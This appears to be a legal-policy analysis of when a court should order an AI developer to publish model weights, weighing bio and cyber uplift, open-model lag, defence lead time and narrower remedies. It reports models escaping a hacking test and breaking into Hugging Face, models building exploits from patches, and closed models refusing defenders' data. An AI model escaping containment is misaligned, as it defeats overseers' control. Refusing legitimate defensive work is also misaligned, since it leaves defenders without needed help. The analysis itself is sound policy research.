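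That argument is weaker now because models do more than look things up. They made novices about four times as accurate on biology problems done at a computer, though mid-2025 models did not clearly help novices in a real laboratory. Open models already score higher than experts on written virology tests, so the existing risk includes a lot of expert-sounding advice that anyone can download.

The existing defences are the difficulty of the laboratory work, companies' checks on DNA orders, and the health services that detect and treat outbreaks. A better model would mostly make the laboratory work easier, although it might also help someone disguise an order.

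The best way to measure the added risk would be a laboratory trial with three groups: one using the internet, one using the best open model, and one using the disputed model with its refusals removed. The marginal risk is the difference between the last two groups' results. Reflection AI's trial of Beam against Kimi K3 made this kind of comparison, but only on written plans. A laboratory version would be slow and expensive, and would need far more people than the eight-week laboratory trial had, so a court will probably have to rely on written tests and expert opinion.

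A finding of "no measurable added risk" is much less reassuring in biology than in software, because the harm would be rare and enormous and new defences against a virus take a long time to build. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release raised the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, and that such a pandemic would kill ten million people. The release would kill an average of 10,000 more people a year, yet no trial would detect the change and most years would pass without such a pandemic.

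### How far open models trail

A release adds risk only until a comparable open model appears anyway. Most people who measure this open-model lag take an open model's score on a test, find the first closed model that scored as high, and count the time between the two. They get different answers because they use different tests.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models on 3 December 2026. When its weights came out on 4 November, it matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Epoch AI uses its own index and averages over several months, so its estimate does not depend on the day of measurement in this way.

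Public tests probably make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions, but by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can prepare a model for a test they have seen. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a similarly long overall lag in its own evaluations, which put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, gets a shorter figure in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), where it estimates the lag from the length of the tasks that models can complete.

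The most detailed public estimate of how far open-weight models trail the frontier in cyberattack is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also tested them on simulated company networks. It trusts the network results less because there were fewer of them. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on Epoch's cyber index and covers the newer GLM-5.3.

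| Ability | Open model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days on 3 December 2026 | Raschka |
| Overall, American models only | Amazon Ergo | 177 days on 3 December 2026 | Raschka |
| Overall | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Length of task | Best open models | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
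| Cyberattack, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI |
| Cyberattack, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| Cyberattack, index of tests | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

The gap between open and closed models on cyberattack seems to have narrowed, even if the last row suggests otherwise. AISI measured the lag between release dates and found six to ten months for models from 2025. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, instead counted back from late October, describing GLM-5.3 as matching the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Its weights had been public for eight weeks by then, so counting back from their release would shorten the lag to about four to five months.

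A party to a lawsuit could find a test to support almost any estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws, and Axios reported that it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known flaws. By that measure the lag was zero. The leading open model also changes quickly. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at cyberattack when it came out in June, though well below the strongest closed American models. CAISI then found that Kimi K3, whose weights came out in July, was better, and GLM-5.3 followed in August. A comparison that an expert wrote in June for a trial would have gone out of date twice by September.

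The cost of running a model matters as well as its ability, because an attacker may prefer a weaker model that they can afford to run many times. A long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

None of these estimates covers biology, and AISI cautions against inferring other abilities from its cyber results. The estimates also leave out models that companies have built but not released. Ordering the release of one of those would give the public a model further ahead of existing open models than any figure in the table suggests.

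### Publishing the leader

On 1 December 2026 Amazon published the weights of Ergo, which scored 323 on the Progress Index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, had already been available to download for four weeks, so Ergo gave misusers very little new unless it is unusually good at something dangerous. If a court had ordered Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368, to be published that day, everyone would have received abilities that no open model had.

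Most developers that publish their best weights are behind the leaders, so voluntary releases usually advance open models in fairly small steps. Litigation is more likely to target a leading company, because leading companies have more money and market power.

If open access to a model adds an expected harm of *h* each month, and a comparable open model would otherwise appear after *L* months, the release adds a total expected harm of roughly *h* × *L*. *L* is close to zero for a trailing model, and was probably between three and eight months for the leading model in 2026. The added harm could be higher than this estimate, because other developers could study and build on the published weights and also release the next open models sooner.

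*L* is also a forecast. AISI warned in the summer that its results did not predict whether open models would match the large jump Claude Mythos Preview made in April. GLM-5.3 came close by the end of August, but the next jump might take longer to copy, or the developer that copies it might decide not to publish its model.

Lambert, who writes about open models, thinks the harm from publishing a leading model is easy to exaggerate. In early autumn he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April. He expected that a leak would have led to more attacks, but that it would have accelerated existing problems rather than caused a new kind of disaster. His evidence was that little had visibly changed in the month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3.

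Researchers then disclosed a series of critical flaws in widely used software, including the programming platform GitLab, during what some people called "Black October". Lambert wrote at the end of the month that he still largely held his view but was nervous about it, and that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period.

Another weakness in his argument is that defenders had already been using Mythos to repair software for almost five months when GLM-5.3's weights came out. We can therefore infer little from a quiet September about what would have happened in April, before those repairs.

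### Defence lead time

The value of those months depends on how fast defenders can use them. For a flaw in a browser, defence lead time has to cover finding the flaw, writing a fix, sending out an update and waiting for users to install it.

AI has made the first part much faster. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, after it got early access to Mythos, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. People who haven't updated their browser are still exposed. To protect them, Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026).

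A fix can make things worse for users who haven't installed it, because attackers can learn from it where the flaw was. Anthropic gave Mythos 18 recent Firefox fixes, and the model built working attacks from eight of them without human help. It then used 21 Windows fixes to build eight attacks that took full control of a computer, even though Microsoft keeps the source code secret. If a court ordered the release of a model like this while updates were still going out, attackers could use it to build attacks from the fixes.

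Mozilla used the months before GLM-5.3's release well, and predicted in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders could now win "decisively". GLM-5.3 still broke into six Firefox versions that autumn. Fixing the old flaws wasn't enough, because Mozilla was still publishing new fixes before its users received them. Defenders need time to change how they work as well as to make repairs.

Firefox also has a professional security team and can update itself. Many hospitals run old equipment that nobody can update quickly. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI said in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. A judge who asks only the makers of popular browsers how long they need will underestimate how long places like hospitals need.

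Defenses against biological threats take even longer to develop. Regulators approved the first COVID-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was a record, and most of the world waited much longer for doses. People preparing for a model's release would also have to guess which virus to defend against, which the COVID-19 vaccine developers already knew. Better screening of DNA orders is the closest equivalent to a software update, but it doesn't protect people once a virus is spreading.

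Most preparations for a pandemic would still be undone after a six-month delay, but the delay would avoid six months of added danger, which could matter a lot when the possible harm is so large.

### Where the method can mislead

If ten releases each raise the expected harm by 10%, together they multiply it by about 2.6, yet each could pass a test based only on how much risk it adds. Refusing the tenth would not undo the other nine, so a court still has to decide based on the risk that the release under review would add. But it can ask the experts to also compare the total risk with the level at a fixed date, as OpenAI does when it measures biological risk against the tools available in 2021. The judge could then see how close the total has come to a level that society can't handle, where even a small addition might be too much.

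The baseline also rises with every release. Now that GLM-5.3 is public, any developer with a similar model can correctly say that publishing it adds no risk. This lets the least careful developer set the standard for the rest, but keeping the similar model private would deprive the public of a useful model without making anyone much safer. The problem is more serious when a court orders the release of the leading model, because the order itself would raise the baseline. Companies such as Reflection AI, which rate their models against other open ones, could then publish more capable models and still call the risk Limited. A court should count those later releases as a consequence of its order.

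Another argument for publication is that determined states will steal the weights anyway, so secrecy only keeps the model from everyone else. Foreign developers do have a motive. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* reports that in July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, accused Moonshot AI of secretly training Kimi K3 on the answers of Anthropic's Fable model. Moonshot had denied such accusations, and copying a model's answers falls far short of stealing its weights.

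Even if a state has stolen the weights, publishing them would add a great deal of risk. A government that steals a powerful model has good reason to keep it to itself, so criminal gangs and lone attackers, whose abilities publication would increase most, would still lack it. Theft is also only a possibility. If there is a 30% chance that one state will get the model this year, publication makes it certain that every state will. The judge can ask the developer in private how well it guards the weights and whether it knows of any theft.

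Secrecy can also slow defenders down. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. ComplexDiscovery reports that the leading American closed models refused to process the data from the attack because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open model it could run itself. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the same systems could fend off millions more attacks. Papadatos thinks this is overstated, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denies that openness reliably helps defenders more than attackers.

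Delangue is right that a company under attack needs a capable model that will not refuse to help. But GLM-5.2 was good enough, even though it was several months behind the best closed models. The incident is therefore a strong argument against banning open models, but a much weaker one for forcing the leading developer to release its model.

### What governments have concluded

Official positions on open weights concern developers who want to publish, so they apply only indirectly to an order forcing an unwilling developer to do so. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, recommended that the government monitor the evidence rather than restrict open weights immediately. ComplexDiscovery notes that this was compatible with the advice of the researchers behind the marginal-risk method.

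The NTIA's advice suited the models of the time. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B that same month, and Raschka puts it only 71 days behind the best closed model. The lag was as short as it is now, but the leading models were much less dangerous, so it mattered less that anyone could soon download something similar. Anyone who cites the NTIA to support releasing a late-2026 model would be relying on evidence about far weaker models.

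The US government has still not restricted open weights. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up classified tests to identify the most capable models and invited developers to give officials access up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. The Next Web says the resulting framework reportedly leaves out open models so far, and Mozilla writes that Washington debated a ban and decided against it. CAISI does test open models, but after their release, too late for its findings to affect that decision.

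Britain's AISI is more worried. It recognises the benefits of open models but says that publishing highly cyber-capable ones creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", and that no current approach guarantees safety. It advises defenders to prepare during the short time before such abilities become available without safeguards.

The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules for AI models, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from two of the four main duties, those on technical documentation and on information for companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations. A leading model would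 very probably exceed that threshold, so its developer could face the full European duties for a model that a court had forced it to publish and that it could no longer control.

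## Deciding at which capability level an order does more harm than good

A judge can have good test results, an estimate of the open-model lag and evidence of how long defenders need, and still not know whether to order publication. A simple calculation shows how to combine these facts. Its figures are invented for illustration, so a court should adopt only the reasoning.

### A worked example

The calculation uses these quantities:

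- *b* is the yearly benefit of public release over the best narrower order.
- *h* is the yearly harm that open access adds. It equals *q* × *L*, where *q* is the added yearly chance of a disaster and *L* is the loss the disaster would cause.
- *g* is the open-model lag.
- *a* is the defence lead time.
- *D* is the delay before release.

The order makes a difference only until a comparable open model appears, so the public gains *b* a year from the release date until then. The harm starts on the same date, but stops early if defenders are ready before the open model appears. For any delay between zero and *g*:

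net value = *b*(*g* − *D*) − *h* × max(0, min(*g*, *a*) − *D*)

Suppose *b* is $2 billion, *L* is $1 trillion and *g* is one year, which is longer than the lag behind most leading models in 2026 but keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Added yearly chance of disaster (*q*) | Time defenders need (*a*) | Delay (*D*) | Benefit | Harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | A year or more | None | $2 billion | $0.5 billion | +$1.5 billion |
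| 0.2% | A year or more | None | $2 billion | $2 billion | Zero |
| 1% | A year or more | None | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |
| 1% | 3 months | None | $2 billion | $2.5 billion | −$0.5 billion |
| 1% | 3 months | 3 months | $1.5 billion | None | +$1.5 billion |

When defenders need a year or more to get ready, immediate release breaks even at a *q* of 0.2%, or one extra chance in 500 each year. The length of the lag does not affect that figure, because a lag of six months would halve both the benefit and the harm. Experts disagree over whether open models are four or eight months behind, but the answer may affect the size of the stakes more than the right decision, unless defenders can get ready in the meantime.

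If defenders can get ready in time, each day of waiting forgoes a day's benefit and avoids a day's harm, so waiting is better whenever *h* is larger than *b*. This can be true even when immediate release would do more good than harm. At a *q* of 0.5% and a defence lead time of three months, immediate release is worth $0.75 billion, but waiting three months is worth $1.5 billion. A judge who considers only whether immediate release would do more good than harm would therefore miss the better order, which is to release the model after three months.

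The wait helps only if defenders use it. The calculation assumes they start work on the first day, which usually requires someone to give them the model.

### Where real figures might come from

Publishing one more model is probably worth less than a claimant would suggest. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimated that buyers could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by moving from closed models to open ones that were cheaper and did better on tests. But those savings were available from models anyone could already download. The figure also excludes the cost of switching, as Eastwood points out in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* Nagle and Yue estimated that people who did use open models saved only $350 million to $1.23 billion.

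These estimates exclude the value of what people learn from open models and build on them, which Nagle and Yue think may be even greater, and the market has since grown. Still, $2 billion a year seems high for a single model, because *b* includes only the benefit that publication adds beyond that of a narrower order.

The loss could be far more than $1 trillion. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) takes 2.5 million deaths as the central estimate for an epidemic started by a lone attacker. It values 12,000 expected deaths at about $100 billion, and at that rate the epidemic would cost about $20 trillion. The break-even value of *q* would then fall from one in 500 to one in 10,000.

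Righetti estimates the chance of such an epidemic by multiplying the number of people with scientific training by the share who could make a virus, the share who would escape detection, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attack spreads. If AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack, Righetti estimates that the yearly chance would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if nobody took further precautions. The 90% range for the higher figure is 0.15% to 13%. Eleven outside reviewers gave a lower median of 0.6%.

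These figures overstate *q* for a court order because they compare a world that has such AI with one that doesn't. The court needs to know how much more dangerous the AI is with public weights than behind a company's safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* comes closer to making that comparison. Its median expert put the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. That estimate fell to 0.4% with closed weights, stronger safeguards and compulsory screening of DNA orders. Closed weights account for only part of that drop, and the forecast covered all the leading models together, whereas a court would order the release of only one.

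### What the calculation leaves out

Multiplying the chance of a loss by its size suits a rare disaster better than ordinary crime. For a model good at hacking, the court would also have to add up many smaller losses, such as ransoms and cancelled operations. The calculation treats the narrower order as free of risk, although someone might steal the weights from a licensee. It also lets savings for software buyers cancel out deaths among people who never used the model.

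It also leaves out the effect on developers. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs to a developer, so companies that publish their models must be counting on later returns. A company that publishes under a court order can't choose which model to release, or when, to earn those returns.

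The best policy remains uncertain even with a more elaborate calculation. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares four policies: controlled access, early access for defenders followed by publication, immediate publication with safeguards, and immediate publication with few restrictions. With Commey's starting figures, early access for defenders narrowly beats immediate publication with safeguards for first place. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of inputs. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of them when the inputs varied over a narrow range, but in 32.3% when they varied over a wide one.

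Commey also lists six inputs that nobody has measured, including how long capable attackers need to find a substitute and how often a company's controls block legitimate defenders. A court should therefore be suspicious of an expert who offers one net figure and can't say which assumptions would reverse it.

### Four capability levels

A court can use the same reasoning without precise figures by deciding which of four levels the model belongs to.

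| Level | Finding that places a model there | Order that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Matched by open models | People can already download a model that does as well, after fine-tuning, in every dangerous subject and at a similar running cost | Publication, if the law supports it |
| Ahead, without serious uplift | The model beats open ones, but even a fine-tuned version gives misusers little extra success | Publication after testing |
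| Serious uplift, defence in time | Misusers would do much better, but defenders can put protection in place before a comparable open model appears | Access for defenders first, then publication once the protection works |
| Serious uplift, defence too late | Misusers would do much better, and a comparable open model is likely to appear before defenders are ready | A narrower order, with a date for reviewing it |

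A model may be at different capability levels in different subjects. A court deciding whether to order its release has to go by the model's level in the most dangerous subject, because the court can't publish the model's skill at translation and withhold its skill at virology.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would have counted as matched in biology when it came out in August 2025. According to Zhang, leading open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well on practical questions. Ordering the release of a matched model does little harm but also little good, since the public already has something similar. The judge should ask what the claimant would gain from the release.

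The best candidates for a compelled release are models that are ahead of the open ones without offering serious uplift, such as a model that is unusually good at legal drafting or a neglected language but only average at dangerous tasks. It is difficult to show that the uplift is small. Even the eight-week laboratory trial could not rule out that AI more than doubled a novice's chances. A finding of "no significant uplift" is therefore insufficient, and the court should ask whether the release would still be worthwhile if the true figure were near the top of the plausible range. Tse and colleagues also advise developers to test again after any material change in a model's training or tools. A court should require new tests if the version it is about to publish differs from the one the experts examined.

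When the uplift is serious but defenders can meet it, the evidence needs to show which organisations will fix what, and by when. Commey proposes tying release to results, such as tested fixes, protected systems and help for organisations that could not otherwise install the fixes. Setting only a release date may achieve very little. Suppose defenders take an average of two years to deploy a protection, and capable attackers take an average of three months to find a substitute for the model. Under Commey's assumptions, a one-year head start gives a defender only an 11% chance of being protected before the attackers have the ability.

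*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that much critical infrastructure runs for years with known flaws. Some of it can't be shut down long enough to repair, and some depends on software whose maker has gone out of business. A model that is good at attacking these systems belongs with models that help make biological viruses, in the level where defence comes too late. Hacking will often look easier to defend against than this, because the makers of browsers and phones can send out repairs within days.

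Tse and colleagues use a similar three-zone scheme. They would publish models in the green zone, stage or restrict the release of those in the yellow zone, and suspend the release of those in the red zone. They also think that whether an ability is acceptable can depend on how well prepared a society is. This supports dividing dangerous models according to the state of the defences, and it means a court can't simply copy another country's decision.

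### Would a fixed threshold be better?

Hendrycks and colleagues want to spread dual-use technology widely when it favours defence, but to withhold it when it favours attack and could cause a catastrophe. They think biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure clearly favour the attacker, so they would restrict any model that can help create weapons of mass destruction, without weighing its costs and benefits.

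This has an advantage over the calculation. A judge who used the formula, and whom a claimant had persuaded that *b* was $20 billion a year, would approve a release that added a 1% yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster. Most of the people killed would have had no say in the lawsuit and no share of the $20 billion.

A threshold based only on a model's ability may protect nobody. Özcan and colleagues describe how Anthropic warned in 2025 that its model Claude Opus 4 might pose a high risk from biological and other weapons, while DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download, scored higher on general tests. General tests don't measure danger directly, so R1 may still have been safer. If it was just as dangerous, a ban on releasing Opus 4 would have denied the public a useful model, while people who wanted to misuse a model could still have used R1.

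The sensible compromise is for the court to compare the model with existing open models first, then apply a fixed rule. If the model would give attackers serious uplift that open models don't, and defenders can't be ready in time, the court should refuse to order its release, however large a benefit the claimant promises.

### Is concentrated power the greater danger?

Some people think keeping leading models closed is itself the danger. Konwinski argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) that society avoids catastrophic failure through broad participation, and that a handful of private companies should not control access to the most advanced AI. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, object that attempts to stop AI from spreading are fragile because they depend on a single chokepoint. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's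 *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they prefer to build defences throughout society. Narayanan adds in slides for a World Bank conference that restrictions make shocks more sudden when they come.

Commey's analysis partly supports this view. A state or a large criminal group may be able to steal a model, copy it by training on its answers, or use a foreign one, but a small hospital can't. If capable attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, secrecy extends the time during which the attackers have better tools. However, casual attackers have few other ways to get the same ability, so a public release would give them nearly all of it at once. The court therefore has to consider each group separately.

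*b* can also include a lower risk that concentrated power is abused. If publishing a model cut the yearly chance of an abuse costing $1 trillion by 0.1 percentage points, that would add $1 billion a year. The reduction is at least as hard to estimate as the chance of a disaster, but a judge has no good reason to assume that it is zero.

It is less clear that publishing one model would lower the chance by that much, since the company would keep its computers, its staff and whatever it trained next. Konwinski wants a shared research institution with enormous computing power, leading researchers and access to advanced models, and a court can't create that by ordering a company to release a model. Licensing the model to several competitors and universities would spread some of the same power with much less risk.

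Others who worry about concentrated power also accept some restrictions. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) treats competition between open, public and private AI as a check on companies, but recommends some central controls to prevent catastrophe. It also warns that too much centralisation creates its own point of failure. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that limiting access may undermine safety, but accepts that restrictions are not always counterproductive. Concern about concentrated power is a good reason to oppose permanent bans and make narrower orders generous, but not to publish a model that helps people make viruses.

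### Can anyone estimate the chance of a disaster?

Other critics doubt that *q* means anything. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) objected to judging danger mainly by what a model knows, and called for analysis of every stage of an attack, including materials, skills and laboratories. Righetti attempted something like this a year later, but the answers still varied very widely. The Epoch AI article *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that existing tests arguably miss important physical obstacles, the main reason sceptics give for doubting the danger.

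Expert forecasts have not been reliable, underestimating how well models would do on a written test and overestimating how much they would help in a laboratory. In an early survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, most participants expected AI to take until after 2030 to match a top team of virologists on a written test, but o3 had already done so by April 2025. The institute later asked 77 people to predict the results of the eight-week laboratory trial. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would complete the core tasks, but only 5% did. The virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%.

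The two surveys are also hard to reconcile. In the earlier one, the median expert put the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic at 1.5% if AI matched those virologists. In the second, held after o3 matched them, the median was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% once the forecasters saw the laboratory results. The surveys had different participants and defined an epidemic slightly differently. Still, in the worked example, a rise to 1.5% would be a clear reason to refuse publication, while publication could still be allowed at a total risk of 0.2%.

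Kapoor and Narayanan avoid this problem in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* by making predictions without trying to quantify probabilities. A judge deciding whether to sign a publication order can't avoid it as easily, because signing means accepting that the added chance of disaster is low enough, even if nobody has written down a figure.

The judge can instead ask experts whether the added chance is above or below the break-even value, which is an easier question. Two witnesses who estimate the chance at one in 5,000 and one in 50,000 disagree tenfold, but both estimates are well below the break-even value of one in 500. If the plausible range includes the break-even value, the result depends on who has to prove what.

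### Who should have to prove what

A claimant who asks a court to order a model's release should have to persuade it that publication would do more good than harm. Someone who wants to ban a voluntary release should have to show that it is dangerous, because a ban takes away the developer's freedom to publish. That reason doesn't apply when the developer doesn't want to publish and the claimant is asking the state to force them to.

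Suppose the added yearly chance of disaster is either 0.05% or 1%, defenders need at least a year, and the judge must choose between publishing now and not publishing. In the worked example, publication gains $1.5 billion if the lower figure is right and loses $8 billion if the higher one is, so it is worth the risk only if the judge is more than 84% sure of the lower figure. American civil cases usually require just over 50%. The stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", which American courts already use for some civil questions, would fit much better.

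Özcan and colleagues go further and want developers to open models only on credible evidence that someone can effectively reduce the risks. They rightly warn that the lack of a catastrophe so far does not show that open models are safe. But existing tests can't prove safety, so a court should ask instead for strong evidence that the likely harm is smaller than the benefit, which is hard but possible to provide.

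The claimant can't meet any standard without the developer's help, because the developer has the model. The court should order the developer to give independent testers the weights under secure conditions, along with its own test results. If the developer hides evidence, fining it for contempt would be safer than assuming, as courts often do, that the evidence would have hurt its case. Here that assumption would lead the court to treat the model as harmless and order its release, so the public would bear the risk of the company's misconduct.

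The claimant should have less to prove when an open model appears to match the disputed one. Once independent tests show that the two models perform similarly in each dangerous subject, the developer should have to identify a specific ability that the tests missed. The developer knows its model best, and a general warning about unknown dangers would apply equally to the open model, which people can already download.

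A high standard of proof favours a company that has broken the law and wants to keep its model private. But the claimant can still get a narrower order, and a decision against publication need not be permanent. Commey recommends that anyone deciding on a release write down who would gain access under each option, the evidence for the expected effects, and what would reopen the decision. The court would have good reason to reconsider if a comparable foreign model were released, running costs fell sharply, or defenders failed to install the protections they had promised. In the last case, the judge might postpone a publication date already set.

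## Orders that stop short of public release

A claimant may win the lawsuit but be unable to show that publishing the model would do more good than harm. The judge then has to find another remedy. The table lists six, starting with the one that gives the fewest people access to the model.

| Order | Wrong it suits | What can leak | Who polices it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection under a protective order | Suspected copying, or false statements about the model | Experts' notes, and anything they manage to copy | The judge, who can punish contempt |
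| Access for outside evaluators | A broken promise of safety or openness to scrutiny | Dangerous test results and altered versions of the model | An expert the court appoints, or a public institute |
| Service access on fair terms | Shutting out rivals who need to use the model | Answers that a customer can train a copy on | A monitoring committee and the developer |
| Licence to vetted firms | Shutting out rivals who need their own copy | The weights, from any licensee | A committee that audits the licensees |
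| Escrow with later release | A broken promise to publish | The weights, if someone robs the escrow agent | The agent, and the judge who controls the release |
| Release of an older model | A broken promise to publish | The old weights for good, and clues about newer ones | Nobody, once the model is public |

### Inspection and outside testing

American courts already protect trade secrets during lawsuits. Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can issue a protective order, which limits who may see sensitive material and what they may do with it. In software cases, the other side's experts usually read source code on a computer with no internet connection, print a limited number of pages, and promise to keep what they learn secret.

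This works for weights too, if the experts test the model without getting a copy. The court can also limit the connection speed so that stealing the weights would take too long. An expert reading the model's answers needs very little data, but copying a 217 GB model at 10 kilobytes a second would take about eight months.

Whoever runs the machine used for an inspection can still disrupt it. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over the use of its articles, the newspaper's experts searched OpenAI's training data on machines that OpenAI provided. In November 2024 the newspaper's lawyers told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased some of the experts' work. The lawyers said they had no reason to think this was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a change of settings that the newspaper had requested. A neutral operator would have prevented this dispute between the parties.

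Inspection mostly produces evidence. It can show that a model reproduces a novelist's books, which helps a judge decide how much the developer owes, but the public gets nothing from it directly.

Outside evaluators can do more for the public because they may publish what they find. An order giving them access suits a company that promised safety or openness and then kept outsiders from checking its claims. The court should choose the evaluators and let them test the model with its refusals removed. The developer should be able to remove only details that would help an attacker from their reports, or it will remove embarrassing ones too. Any version the evaluators fine-tune to be more dangerous should stay on the secure machines where they made it.

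### Service access on fair terms

A rival that the developer has cut off or overcharged may only need to use the model. The court can order the developer to serve that rival on the same terms as other customers, which leaves the filters, logs and account checks in place. But the developer could give its rivals slower service, and a rival could train its own model on the answers it receives.

Judge Amit Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia faced similar problems with Google, which he had found in 2024 to have illegally kept its monopolies in search and search advertising. His *Final Judgment* (2025) ordered Google to supply search results to approved competitors under five-year contracts, as quickly and reliably as it serves its other customers. In the first year, a competitor can use Google's results for at most 40% of its American searches. That share then falls, so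 that competitors have to build their own search engines. Google can keep its usual ban on scraping the results, which is roughly equivalent to a ban on distilling a model.

Google can act immediately against a competitor that it believes has broken the contract for search results, as long as it tells an oversight committee at the same time. Under the advertising contract, it must give a warning first. If the government then goes to court, Google must wait at least two weeks unless the judge rules sooner.

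An order about a capable AI model should let the developer suspend a customer immediately if it suspects an attack, but require it to wait before cutting off a rival over an unpaid bill.

### Who counts as a qualified competitor

Mehta also ordered Google to give competitors copies of some of its data. This is the closest real example of an order to license model weights. Google must hand over a list of the web pages it has indexed, with facts such as when it last visited each one, and the user data behind two of its statistical models for search. It can charge only the extra cost of supplying the data.

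The user-data order does not cover "algorithms, ranking signals, or post-trained LLMs" (finished language models). Mehta worried that Google would extend its dominance from search to AI chatbots, but he didn't make it share the models behind them. In the advertising case, another judge likewise refused to make Google publish its auction rules.

Only a "qualified competitor" can get the data or the search results. It may be a search engine, a seller of search advertisements or the maker of an AI chatbot that answers general questions, or a company planning to become one. It has to pass four tests:

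1. It meets data-security standards that the committee recommends and the plaintiffs, the federal government and a large group of states, approve.
2. It agrees to regular security and privacy audits by the committee.
3. It shows the plaintiffs a credible plan to invest and compete.
4. It poses no risk to the national security of the United States.

Licensees can't share or sell the data without permission, and may use it only to serve their own users.

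Mehta did not define a national-security risk. Google wanted the court to decide whether applicants passed these tests, but he replied in his *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that enforcing the judgment was the plaintiffs' job. Leaving the decision to the plaintiff is sensible when the plaintiff is a government that can consult its intelligence agencies. In a private lawsuit like Musk's, the plaintiff might own one of the applicants, so the court would need to find someone else to vet them.

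Competitors must also qualify again every year. Google asked for this because a company might get the data and then abandon its plan to compete. The plaintiffs called it "unnecessary red tape" and preferred audits when something looked suspicious. Mehta agreed with Google because audits happen "in hindsight, not with foresight". His reasoning applies even more strongly to model weights. A search company that loses its approval gets no new data, and the data it has goes out of date, but a stolen or misused model keeps working.

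Each licensee adds a place from which the weights could leak. If each had a 2% chance of leaking them in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak among ten licensees would be about 18%. A court can reduce this risk by requiring that the weights stay on a few secure machines that the licensees share.

Under another principle in Mehta's opinion, courts resolve doubts about the remedy in the government's favour once it has proved an antitrust violation. That is fair between the government and a monopolist, but it could be dangerous if a judge applied it to model weights, because doubt about whether a model helps people make viruses affects people outside the case. Mehta did consider outsiders when the evidence supported it. He refused to ban Google's payments to phone and browser makers partly because the ban would have hurt those companies.

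### The committee that checks

The committee has five experts. The federal government, a group of states led by Colorado, and Google each chose one, and those three members chose the other two. Google pays for the committee, which can interview Google's staff, inspect its documents and read its source code. The committee reports to the plaintiffs every three months for three years and every six months after that, and must warn them immediately if it suspects a breach. It can only make recommendations. *Designing the Technical Committee* (2026), a report from KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, calls a similar committee "instrumental" in carrying out the American judgment against Microsoft two decades ago.

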